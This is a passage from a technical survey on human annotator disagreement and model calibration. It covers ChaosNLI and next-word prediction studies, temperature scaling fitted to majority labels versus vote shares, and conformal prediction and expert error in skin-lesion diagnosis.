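*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) applied the distribution error to language models that answer from a written prompt. The later of two GPT-3 versions had an error of 0.37 on the SNLI pairs and 0.40 on the MNLI pairs, and its predictions were further from the votes than RoBERTa's on every part of ChaosNLI. They were also far too certain, with entropy below 0.1 on most items, while the entropy of the votes on the SNLI and MNLI pairs was mostly between 0.8 and 1.

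Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them weigh rival readings. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such open models on ChaosNLI. After reasoning, their probabilities were usually closer to the human votes, sometimes even as accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning written by every other model. On the MNLI pairs, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the votes. Which model read the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning therefore determined which label was most probable but had much less effect on the probabilities as a whole.

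It is harder to say how close these models are to human votes. Chen and colleagues turned raw scores into probabilities by dividing each score by their sum. Scores of 20, 15 and 15 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the usual softmax formula would give the top label about 0.99. They also ran a check with softmax, but at a temperature of 10, which flattens the result too. The split between the effects of text and model still appeared in that check, but we can't compare their distances with those of Nie and colleagues.

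The exact-predictor argument suggests that training a model towards the majority label will move its predictions further from the vote shares even as its accuracy improves. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Rewarding the model for putting probability on the majority label raised its accuracy on ChaosNLI from 0.603 to 0.699, but also raised its Jensen–Shannon distance from the votes from 0.375 to 0.477. A reward based on the vote shares improved both accuracy and distance, so higher accuracy doesn't require a greater distance from the votes.

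### Predicting the next word

In ChaosNLI, people choose among two or three labels. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) applied the test to next-word prediction, the task that language models train on, where thousands of answers are possible. They used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people supplied the next word for each of 2,687 passage beginnings. They sampled words from the models for the same beginnings and compared the frequencies with those of the human answers. As a human control, they split the people's answers in half and used one half to predict the other.

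| Predictor | ECE against the most common human word | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The human answers have the worst ECE and ChatGPT's list of 40 words has the best, although that list is the furthest from what people wrote when measured by distance. When Ilia and Aziz used all the human answers to predict the most common word among them, the ECE was 0.60. This is the exact predictor, so the formula implies that the most common word got 40% of the answers on average.

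The 0.57 in the table is somewhat inflated because the half that makes the predictions also helps decide which word is most common. When scored against the other half's most common word, the people get 0.32 and GPT-2 gets 0.19, so the people's score is still higher.

The human distance of 0.42 looks large for a control because two groups of twenty people will write many different words by chance alone. The baseline for the models' distances is therefore 0.42, not zero. To gauge the gap, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's predictions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% of them before the errors looked like those between people.

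The models fell short of the human control even when Ilia and Aziz grouped words by meaning or by part of speech instead of using exact matching, which counts "wasp" and "hornet" as a complete miss. GPT-2 did worst where many next words were plausible. Ilia and Aziz think that training with human feedback made ChatGPT worse, which is plausible, though ChatGPT differs from the other two models in many other ways.

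In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared the Pythia models, which share their training data and differ in size, with at least 100 human answers for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Larger models generally ranked words more as people did, but when three quarters of the people gave the same word, even the best model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. The models still gave human answers too little probability when Jacobs and Grobol left out every word that no person had written. The largest model they tested has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

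*Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) repeated the Provo test with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. On held-out passages, the distance between the model and people was 0.812, compared with 0.443 between two groups of people. Further training on the original passages, with one continuation each, barely reduced the distance (to 0.805). Training on all the human answers reduced it to 0.499, and training on only the most common answer reduced it to 0.563, so a majority target does not always move a model away from people. It probably helped here because Mistral started so far from people that learning the most common word was enough to bring it much closer. However, training on all the human answers made the model less likely to give the reference answer to factual questions with a single answer.

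## Temperature scaling fitted to the majority vote

Researchers usually fit the temperature on separate items, not on the test items as Baan and colleagues did. They choose the temperature that minimises log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label, which in practice is the majority label. Linwei Tao and three colleagues work out how fitting to the majority label affects confidence when people disagree, and then fit the temperature to the votes instead, in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*.

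### An item with a 70/30 vote

Suppose 70% of annotators call a reply sarcastic and 30% do not. Log loss against the majority label depends only on the probability the model gives to "sarcastic", while log loss against the votes averages the losses for the two labels, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

| Probability given to the majority label | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|
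| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The loss against the votes is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.7, but the loss against the majority label keeps falling as that probability rises towards 1. If the model starts at 0.9, a temperature of 2.6 brings it down to 0.7, whereas fitting to the majority label pushes the temperature towards zero.

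On a whole data set, the model's mistakes stop the temperature from falling to zero. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every item, and a model assigns probability 0.9 to its answer each time and picks the majority label on 85% of items. Fitting to majority labels lowers its confidence to 0.85. But a randomly drawn annotator agrees with the model's answer 64% of the time (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3), so fitting to the votes lowers its confidence to 0.64.

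| Fitted to | Temperature | Confidence | ECE against majority labels | ECE against sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Majority labels | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Votes | 3.82 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0 |

The last column shows the measure Tao and colleagues use in place of ordinary ECE. They randomly draw one label per item in proportion to its vote shares, compute ECE against those labels, and average the result over 100 draws.

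### Two propositions about the bias

The first proposition concerns a group of items whose majority labels all have vote shares below 1. If the model assigns each majority label a probability above its vote share, fitting to majority labels yields a lower temperature than fitting to votes. Both temperatures can still be above 1.

The ordering needs weaker assumptions than these. The two losses differ by a simple term:

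loss against votes = loss against majority labels + g / T

Here T is the temperature and g is how far the majority label's raw score exceeds the vote-weighted average of the raw scores, averaged over the items. For the 70/30 item at a probability of 0.9, the two raw scores are 2.2 apart, so g is 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66, which is the gap between the two losses in the table. If g is positive, the extra term shrinks as T grows, so the loss against the votes is still falling at the temperature that minimizes the loss against the majority label. Fitting to the majority label therefore gives a temperature too low for the votes if the model mostly ranks that label first on divided items, even if it was underconfident to begin with.

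The second proposition is that the harm grows with disagreement. If the model's confidence is roughly unrelated to the entropy of the votes, and the majority share falls as entropy rises, then the expected gap between the model's confidence and the vote share of its answer never shrinks as entropy rises. The proof also assumes, without justification, that confidence is at least as high as the vote share. Otherwise the gap can shrink. For example, a model with confidence 0.8 everywhere is off by 0.2 on unanimous items and exactly right on items with an 80/20 vote.

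The data mostly follow this pattern. After ordinary temperature scaling, the average gap is about 2 percentage points on images that nearly everyone labels the same way and about 18 on the most disputed images.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses how this bias depends on the number of annotators in a logistic model with two labels. The model recovers the right probabilities when fitted to individual labels, but when fitted to the majority of m labels, it converges to raw scores that are too large by a factor that grows like the square root of m. Going from 25 annotators per item to 100 would roughly double the inflation, because the majority of 100 people is more predictable than the majority of 25. In Tao and colleagues' image data, the error of ordinary temperature scaling against sampled labels also rises with the number of annotations per image.

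Cheng and colleagues show, however, that when annotators' responses do not fit the model, majority labels can give a better classifier as the number of annotators grows, although its probabilities are still too extreme.

### A small simulation and two data sets

Tao and colleagues first show the bias on artificial data. Points fall into three clusters on a plane. Annotators agree about the outer two and split 70/30 over the middle one, where the majority label is always the same. A small network trained on the majority labels has an ECE of 3.25% against majority labels and 6.26% against sampled labels. Fitting a temperature to majority labels gives 0.62, which sharpens the probabilities. This lowers the ECE against majority labels to 1.11% but raises the ECE against sampled labels to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a model certain of every majority label would have an ECE of 10%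 against sampled labels, so the fitted model's probabilities reflect almost none of the disagreement.

The real data are ChaosNLI's inference pairs and CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 51 human labels per photograph. The calibration was fitted on half of the items and tested on the other half. The table gives ECE against sampled labels, in per cent, for two image classifiers and two language classifiers.

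| Calibration | ResNet-50, images | ViT-B/16, images | RoBERTa-Large, text | DeBERTa-v3, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| One temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| One temperature per item, majority labels | 4.40 | 4.54 | 11.36 | 13.09 |
| Linear map of all scores, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| One temperature, vote shares | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
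| One temperature, one random annotation per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Linear map of all scores, vote shares | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| One temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

Fitting to majority labels reduced the error here, unlike in the simulation, because all four models started out so overconfident that fitting to either majority labels or votes flattened their probabilities. But majority labels did not flatten them enough. The fitted temperature for ResNet-50 was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with votes, and for DeBERTa-v3 it was 3.81 and 5.28. More majority labels would not have helped, since the error was about the same whether the fit used 5% of the calibration items or all of them.

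For the images one can say how little was gained. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) reports that the most popular label on CIFAR-10H receives 95.4% of the votes on average. A model that was certain of every majority label would therefore have an ECE of about 4.6% against sampled labels, and the two models fitted to majority labels are barely below that. (Tao and colleagues put average agreement on this data set at about 80%, which is hard to square with their own results.)

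Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison with smaller models on the same two data sets. The temperature fitted to votes was higher in all nine combinations of model and data, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for text. The text figures probably overstate the effect of fitting to votes instead of majority labels, because Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote temperature on ChaosNLI itself, whose pairs were picked for being contested. In five of the six text comparisons, the vote temperature also gave the lower ECE against *majority* labels. This should not happen if the majority-label temperature suited the ChaosNLI items, so some of the difference must come from moving to harder text. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same items, so their smaller ratios, about 1.4 to 1.6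 where they report both temperatures, are the better estimate.

### One annotation per item is enough

Fitting the temperature to votes doesn't require many votes per item. When Tao and colleagues kept only one randomly drawn annotation for each calibration item, the error for all four models was within half a percentage point of the error they got using the full vote shares. With ResNet-50, the temperature averaged 3.17 over five repetitions, compared with 3.18 when they used every vote.

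This works because the loss on a random label equals, on average, the loss on the full vote. With a 70/30 vote, a predicted probability of 0.9 for the majority answer has a loss of 0.105 on seven labels in ten and 2.303 on the other three, so the mean is again 0.765. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this equality for any number of labels. Each label is a poor estimate of the vote on its own image, but fitting estimates only one number from 5,000 images, so the noise averages out.

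The noise from drawing labels matters more when training a whole network than when fitting a single temperature, because a network with millions of parameters can memorise a particular draw. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10H with labels drawn from the votes. Drawing a new label for each image on every pass through the data worked as well as training on the vote shares. When they kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the log loss against the votes rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

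The annotation must also come from a randomly chosen annotator. A data set that stores only the majority label lacks the individual annotations the method needs, even if five annotators labeled each item. For this purpose, keeping one of the five labels at random would have been better than keeping the majority label.

### More flexible calibration

More flexible methods did not fix the failure of temperature scaling. With majority labels as the target, the two in the table's third and fourth rows did slightly worse than a single temperature on every model. One predicts a separate temperature for each item from features such as the model's top probability and its margin over the runner-up. The other, Dirichlet calibration, passes the raw scores for all labels through a fitted linear map, which has 110 parameters for ten classes.

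The linear map is the cleaner test of the target's effect, because Tao and colleagues fitted it to vote shares as well as to the majority vote. When fitted to vote shares, it beat the single temperature on all four models. For RoBERTa-Large, switching from the majority vote to vote shares cut the map's error from 11.55% to 2.57%, while the extra parameters changed the error by at most one percentage point under either target.

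### Doing without annotator data

Many data sets have only majority labels. For these, Tao and colleagues propose a variant that infers the amount of disagreement from the model. They average the probabilities that the uncalibrated model gives to the majority labels of the calibration items, and subtract that average from 1 to get ε. Then they replace each majority label with a softened target, which puts 1 − ε on the majority label and spreads ε evenly over all the labels, including that one. They fit one temperature to these targets. If the average probability is 0.8 and there are three labels, the majority label gets 0.867 and the others get 0.067 each.

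The results, in the last row of the table, are surprisingly good for a method that uses no dissenting votes. But the method assumes that the average probability the model gives to labels other than the majority label is about as large as the disagreement among people, and nothing in the procedure checks this. The model from the earlier example gives 0.9 to its answer and is right on 85% of items. Its average probability for the majority label is 0.78, so ε is 0.22. The fitted confidence is 0.77 however the votes split, because the calculation doesn't use the split. If the votes are 70/30, the correct figure is 0.64, and the method has moved the confidence only about a third of the way there from 0.85. If the votes are 95/5, the correct figure is 0.815, and the fitted confidence is too low.

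If a model always predicted the majority label with certainty, its ε would be zero, and the method would leave it certain however much people disagreed. Part of the method's success therefore comes from the models' mistakes, which happen to be about frequent enough to produce the right amount of uncertainty. As models get better at predicting the majority label, their mistakes will add less and less uncertainty.

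A fixed amount of label smoothing is no safer. Setting ε to 0.1 reduced RoBERTa-Large's error on ChaosNLI from 10.55% to 6.46%, but in the same set of runs it raised ResNet-50's error on the images from 3.90% to 7.44%. With ten classes, this setting gives the majority label a target probability of 0.91, while the average share of people who chose that label was 0.954. Someone has to collect at least a sample of individual labels to know whether smoothing will raise or lower the error.

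### Whether to keep ECE at all

A model that predicts the vote shares exactly has an ECE of zero against sampled labels, apart from chance variation in a finite test set. Switching the target to sampled labels therefore resolves Baan and colleagues' main objection to ECE. Tao and colleagues defend keeping ECE on practical grounds, because a user can learn from it how often a randomly chosen annotator will agree with an answer given at 70% confidence.

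Calibrating to the votes makes confidence too low for users who must predict what most people would say about a divided item. Tao and colleagues think this is rarely a problem, because the votes and the majority label coincide where people agree. For the remaining cases, they suggest calibrating to the votes first and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. If the first step is also temperature scaling, however, the second undoes it. Dividing ResNet-50's scores by 3.18 and then refitting to majority labels returns the total temperature to 2.03, the value fitted to majority labels alone, so a user who needs both probabilities has to keep both temperatures.

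The other part of Baan and colleagues' argument still holds when ECE is computed against sampled labels. They want a model's probabilities to match the vote shares on each item, but ECE compares averages. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two items on which its answer has vote shares of 0.9 and 0.5. The average share is 0.7, so the ECE is zero, though the model is off by 0.2 on both items.

Items can share a confidence score but differ in their true probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error grouping loss. They found it in modern image and text classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to the confidence of language models. It estimates a lower bound on the loss by splitting answers with the same score into subgroups and comparing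 the subgroups' error rates.

The ChaosNLI results show the same cancellation. After temperature scaling on majority labels, DeBERTa-v3 has an ECE of 11.6% against sampled labels. But when Tao and colleagues group the items by vote entropy and measure the gap between confidence and vote share on each item, the average gap is between 19 and 25 points in every group. Confidence must be too high on some items and too low on others within the same bin.

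One of their calibrators shows how far the two kinds of error can diverge. It replaces the model's confidence with the average vote share of answers that had similar confidence, which almost guarantees a low ECE. On RoBERTa-Large its ECE is 2.65%, a quarter of the ECE after ordinary temperature scaling. But its log loss against the votes is worse, at 0.934 compared with 0.886, and so is its Brier score.

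### What the Brier scores measure

The Brier score is calculated for each item separately, so it should expose errors that ECE averages away. With several labels, it sums the squared differences over all of them. Tao and colleagues give a formula that compares the model's probabilities with the vote shares, but the scores they report look too large to have come from that formula.

On ChaosNLI, the calibrated models' scores run from 0.509 to 0.743. A uniform model, which gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, would score at most 0.42, so every calibrated model in the study would be further from the votes. The uniform model's squared distance from the votes on an item is the sum of the squared vote shares minus 1/3, which is never more than the majority share minus 1/3. The average majority share is 0.75 on the SNLI pairs and no higher on the MNLI pairs, which gives the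 limit of 0.42.

A stricter check rules it out. The squared distance between two distributions can't exceed the log loss minus the entropy of the votes, when both use natural logarithms. After fitting to votes, RoBERTa-Large has a log loss of 0.862. Nie and colleagues give the average vote entropy of the SNLI pairs as 0.80, which converts to 0.55 with natural logarithms if they measured in bits and otherwise stays 0.80. The MNLI pairs tend to have higher entropy. Even with an entropy of 0.55, the squared distance could be at most 0.31, but the reported score is 0.520.

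The sizes do fit a comparison with sampled labels. If p is the model's distribution and π the vote shares, then the expected score is

average of Σ(pₖ − labelₖ)² = Σ(pₖ − πₖ)² + (1 − Σπₖ²)

where labelₖ is 1 for the sampled label and 0 for the rest. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh derive the same split when they analyse training on sampled labels. The first term on the right is the model's error. The second is the chance that two randomly drawn annotators disagree, which no model can reduce. For a 70/30 item it is 0.42, so human disagreement would account for most of a score of 0.52. Dogah, who compares with vote shares, gets scores between 0.14 and 0.32 on ChaosNLI with weaker models.

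The disagreement term is the same for every method tested on the same items, so it doesn't change how the methods rank. But it does make percentage improvements look smaller. Changing the target from majority labels to votes lowers RoBERTa-Large's score from 0.537 to 0.520, or about 3%. If 0.42 of each figure is disagreement, the model's own error fell from 0.117 to 0.100, or about 15%. That gain is real, but much smaller than the drop in ECE, which was more than two thirds.

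For the two items predicted at 0.7, the score against sampled labels is 0.42, of which 0.34 is the disagreement term and 0.08 is the error that ECE misses. On a large test set, two annotations per item are enough to separate these parts, because the fraction of items whose two annotations differ estimates the disagreement term directly.

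## Skin diagnosis, where experts disagree but a right answer may exist

Calibrating a model to the votes makes sense if the model should predict the votes. This is less obvious for a photograph of a skin lesion than for a sarcastic reply, because the patient has a particular condition regardless of what the doctors think.

Two overlapping teams from Google and Google DeepMind studied this problem in 2023, using the photographs from *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019). Their test set has 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists gave each case a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions they found plausible. To combine the lists, the teams gave a condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, splitting the weight between tied conditions. They then added each condition's weights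 across dermatologists and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. The condition with the most weight counts as the majority label.

One case appears in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, by Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023). Six dermatologists saw the same lesion, and five of them listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, though only one listed nothing else. Four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and tended to rank it higher. The formula gives hemangioma 33% of the weight and melanoma 27%, so the official answer is hemangioma. (These weights are not quite vote shares, because one doctor hesitating between two conditions can count the same as two doctors who disagree.)

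### Sets of diagnoses

With this much disagreement, a list of candidates may be more useful than one diagnosis. Conformal prediction is a method for producing such lists, or sets, so that they contain the right label at a rate the user chooses. If α is the share of misses the user will accept, Y the right label and C(X) the set for case X, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The method needs a trained model and some calibration cases with known labels. For each calibration case, the model gives the right label some probability. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the tenth lowest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every label to which the model gives at least that probability. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the guarantee holds even for a bad model, whose sets will be larger.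 But the guarantee is an average over cases, so the sets can contain the right label less than 90% of the time on difficult ones.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong when we treat the majority label as the right one. In an invented example, dermatologists all agree that 50 of 100 moles are nevi, the ordinary harmless kind. For each of the other 50, 60% of the dermatologists say nevus, 30% melanoma and 10% something else. The model predicts these shares exactly, and the target coverage is 90%.

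| Labels used for calibration | Cut-off | Set for a contested mole | Sets containing a random dermatologist's label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.6 | nevus | 80% | 1 |
| Sampled labels | 0.3 | nevus, melanoma | 95% | 1.5 |

Among the majority labels, the model never gives a probability below 0.6, so the cut-off excludes a cancer that three dermatologists in ten suspect. The model is perfect, and the calibration labels alone cause the failure. (Ties in the scores explain why the second row overshoots 90%.)

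On the real photographs, Stutz and colleagues set the target at 73% because the classifier's top three conditions included the majority label that often. Sets calibrated to majority labels covered only 62% of the dermatologists' weight in the split they illustrate, and fell about ten points short of the target on average. A clinic would presumably want a target much higher than 73%, so the size of the gap is specific to this experiment.

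The proposed fix, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels for each calibration case in proportion to the weights and computes the cut-off from those labels. Coverage reached 73% on average, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Coverage of the majority label rose by about as much, so someone who only wants the majority label gets larger sets than necessary.

With one label drawn per case, the original guarantee of 1 − α holds for a label drawn from expert opinion. The cut-off then depends on which labels happen to be drawn, which is a reason to draw ten per case instead. But ten copies of the same photograph are not exchangeable with a new one, so the proven guarantee is weaker. Each round of draws gives a candidate label a p-value, roughly the fraction of calibration scores no higher than its own, and these p-values are averaged across rounds. For the right label,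 a single p-value is α or below with probability at most α, but an average of several related p-values can be that low with probability up to 2α. The proven rate is therefore 1 − 2α, which is 46% for the skin experiment, although the observed rate was 73%. Setting aside part of the calibration data to correct the averaged p-values raises the guarantee to almost 1 − α.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, prove a coverage guarantee of 1 − α with several labels per case and without an extra data split. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative quantities with an expected value of at most 1. Averaging e-values preserves that property, so the guarantee avoids the factor of two that averaging p-values introduces.

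### Accuracy against an uncertain reference

The other 2023 paper is about scoring. Suppose two models each name three possible diagnoses for the lesion that received six differing lists. Ordinary evaluation gives both models full marks because both include hemangioma, even though only one includes melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues examine how easily another condition could have come first. They treat the weights as an estimate and draw 1,000 alternative versions from a statistical model of how dermatologists produce their lists. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the fraction of these versions in which a model's candidates include the top condition. The model that leaves out melanoma scores 70%, and the other scores 100%. Under a second statistical model, the scores are 52% and 99%, so they also depend on the choice of statistical model.

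The spread of the draws also depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the correct value, so the paper reports results for a range of values. With complete trust, every draw is the same and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy. At a medium setting, the top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. When the three candidates had to match the three highest-weighted conditions exactly, scores fell steeply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

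Using the coarser categories of low, medium and high risk helped only partly. Many cases remained uncertain, so there is no settled list of high-risk cases on which to measure accuracy.

The adjusted score measures doubt about which condition ranks first, not how divided the dermatologists are. If a thousand dermatologists split 60/40, there is almost no doubt about which condition leads, and a model that names only the leading condition gets a nearly perfect score. The adjustment therefore corrects for small panels, but with a large panel the majority label becomes the standard again.

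*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. In the extreme case, the reference answer is effectively a coin flip between two conditions, so any way of choosing between them is right half the time. On such cases, a low score is weak evidence that a model is bad, and matching a doctor's score is weak evidence that it is an expert.

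Two dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases with Stutz and colleagues. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information, such as inconclusive pictures, and little to mistakes. A doctor seeing the patient in person could ask questions, feel the lesion or take a sample.

### When experts are wrong together

Monte Carlo conformal prediction guarantees a rate of agreement with dermatologists, not with the patient's actual condition. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this but say nothing better is possible when nobody observes the true condition. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf had already warned in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (2021) against treating expert labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain.

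Suppose that 100 lesions look alike, and 20 are melanomas and 80 are nevi, but 90% of dermatologists would call any one of them a nevus and 10% a melanoma. A model that matches the votes gives melanoma a probability of 0.1, half the correct figure. A prediction set containing only "nevus" includes a random dermatologist's label 90% of the time and the true diagnosis 80% of the time. Asking a thousand more dermatologists would give a more precise estimate of the share who say melanoma, but that share would still be half the actual melanoma rate.

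Testing whether this happens requires real readers and an independent diagnosis. Tao and colleagues also tested their calibrators on skin images in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, but they had no public votes for those images, so they simulated nine per image from general rates at which dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every melanoma in that test therefore has the same expected split of votes, whether or not it looks typical. The results can't show how well the calibrators would work on the images that divide dermatologists.

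In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gathered real diagnoses for 270 images from one of the same collections. They first trained five kinds of image classifier and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the classifiers' errors had been unrelated, there would have been about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 hard images and 80 that every classifier got right.

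| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a majority diagnosis | 74 | 152 |
| Majority diagnosis correct | 49 (66%) | 45 (30%) |
| Melanomas that the majority called nevus | 0 of 10 | 18 of 58 |
| Nevi that the majority called melanoma | 3 of 10 | 13 of 26 |

A model that predicted these votes perfectly would have a distribution error of zero but would still classify the same 18 melanomas as harmless. The raters agreed less on the hard images than on the easy ones, with a Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.275 versus 0.456. Their disagreement could therefore have helped a user identify doubtful images, but not diagnose them.

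The 30% does not estimate how well dermatologists do in ordinary practice. The dermatologists in the study worked from images and basic patient data, some of the images were blurred, and the images were chosen based on the classifiers' failures. Choosing images on which every classifier contradicts the recorded diagnosis also tends to pick out records that are wrong. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 hard images, and 245 of those diagnoses were based on histology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. That makes wrong records less likely, if the pathologists were right.

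Votes can also differ from the truth because dermatologists are cautious, since missing a melanoma does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. McNulty (2026) describes a *JAMA Dermatology* study in which specialists with over ten years' experience chose the right diagnosis 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best AI model. AI did better at the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions because it correctly identified 94% to 97% of the benign ones, while the clinicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

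An expert's vote for melanoma can mean "probably melanoma" or "too dangerous to rule out". A model trained to match the votes combines both meanings in one number. If a hospital then lowers its threshold for action because missed cancers are so harmful, it counts that harm twice.

### What a biopsy can settle

Experts can disagree even after a biopsy. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma and melanocytic tumors* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined tissue from 792 suspicious lesions and classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, nevus or other. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions whose final label was non-invasive melanoma.

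Of the 103 invasive melanomas up to a millimetre thick, 34 had no majority diagnosis from the pathologists, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones. When there was no majority, the most experienced pathologist decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and gave that label to 37 of the 72 lesions without a majority. A biopsy therefore nearly settles the diagnosis for thick melanomas, but for early ones it often leads to disagreement among a second group of experts, even though they have better evidence than the first.

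The panel's final diagnosis contradicted the dermatologist's clinical impression in a third of cases. The dermatologists' confidence was informative, though, because the panel contradicted them 18% of the time when they gave the top confidence rating and 41% when they gave the middle one.

If a biopsy exists, the pathologists' diagnosis is a better target than the dermatologists' votes, which are evidence about it. The correct probability of melanoma for a photograph is the share of lesions with that appearance that turn out to be melanomas. When the pathologists disagree, one can sample the reference label from their diagnoses, just as the Monte Carlo method samples from the dermatologists' lists, to avoid treating one person's tie-break as fact.

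Biopsies can't replace dermatologists' votes for every lesion, because doctors mainly biopsy lesions that worry someone. A melanoma that every dermatologist thinks is harmless will seldom be biopsied, so a test set of biopsied lesions leaves out some of the errors experts share. For lesions without a biopsy, votes can still show whether a model agrees with dermatologists about as well as they agree with one another. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) makes this comparison, leaving out one of three dermatologists at a time. It began with 318 cases that all three had found gradable but used only 78, because it had to reconstruct from the public data which diagnoses belonged together. Dermatologists disagreed more on those 78 cases than on the rest, so they are a poor guide to agreement on ordinary cases.

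There is no equivalent of a biopsy for judging whether a post is offensive. If 30% of readers find a post offensive, some of them may have misread it or clicked the wrong button, but no further test could show that the others are wrong about how it strikes them. For offensiveness, the distribution of human labels is the right target, and labels from more readers give a better estimate of it.

When dermatologists disagree about a lesion, one can give more weight to those whose diagnoses biopsies most often confirm. No such record exists for readers of a post, so the choice of which readers to ask depends on whose reaction matters, perhaps that of the site's users or of the group the post is about. Whether the post breaks a moderator's written rule is a different question. The rule may have a correct application that most readers miss. If so, their vote is only evidence of the right answer,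 as the dermatologists' votes are for a lesion.

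## Questions with several valid answers

Some factual questions have more than one right answer. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and people who give different ones aren't disagreeing. A language model that knows all three may give a different one each time someone asks, and a measure based on variation will then rate it as unsure. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (*The Illusion of Certainty*, 2026) argue that common uncertainty measures seem to work well because researchers test them almost entirely on questions with a single right answer.

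### Entropy plus divergence

Write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's distribution, after grouping answers that mean the same thing. The model's expected log loss, also called cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p*), is the aleatoric part. Tomov and colleagues take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*ₖ log(p*ₖ / pₖ), as the epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one. All logarithms are natural.

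For the item with a 70/30 vote, a model that gave the majority label a probability of 0.9 had a log loss of 0.765 against the votes. Of that, 0.611 is the entropy of the vote and 0.154 is the model's error.

Ahdritz and colleagues' decomposition uses only the distributions a model considers possible. This one uses the true distribution, so it measures how wrong the model actually is, but nobody can compute it when the true distribution is unknown. The practical problem is to find a computable substitute.

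### Why entropy works with one right answer

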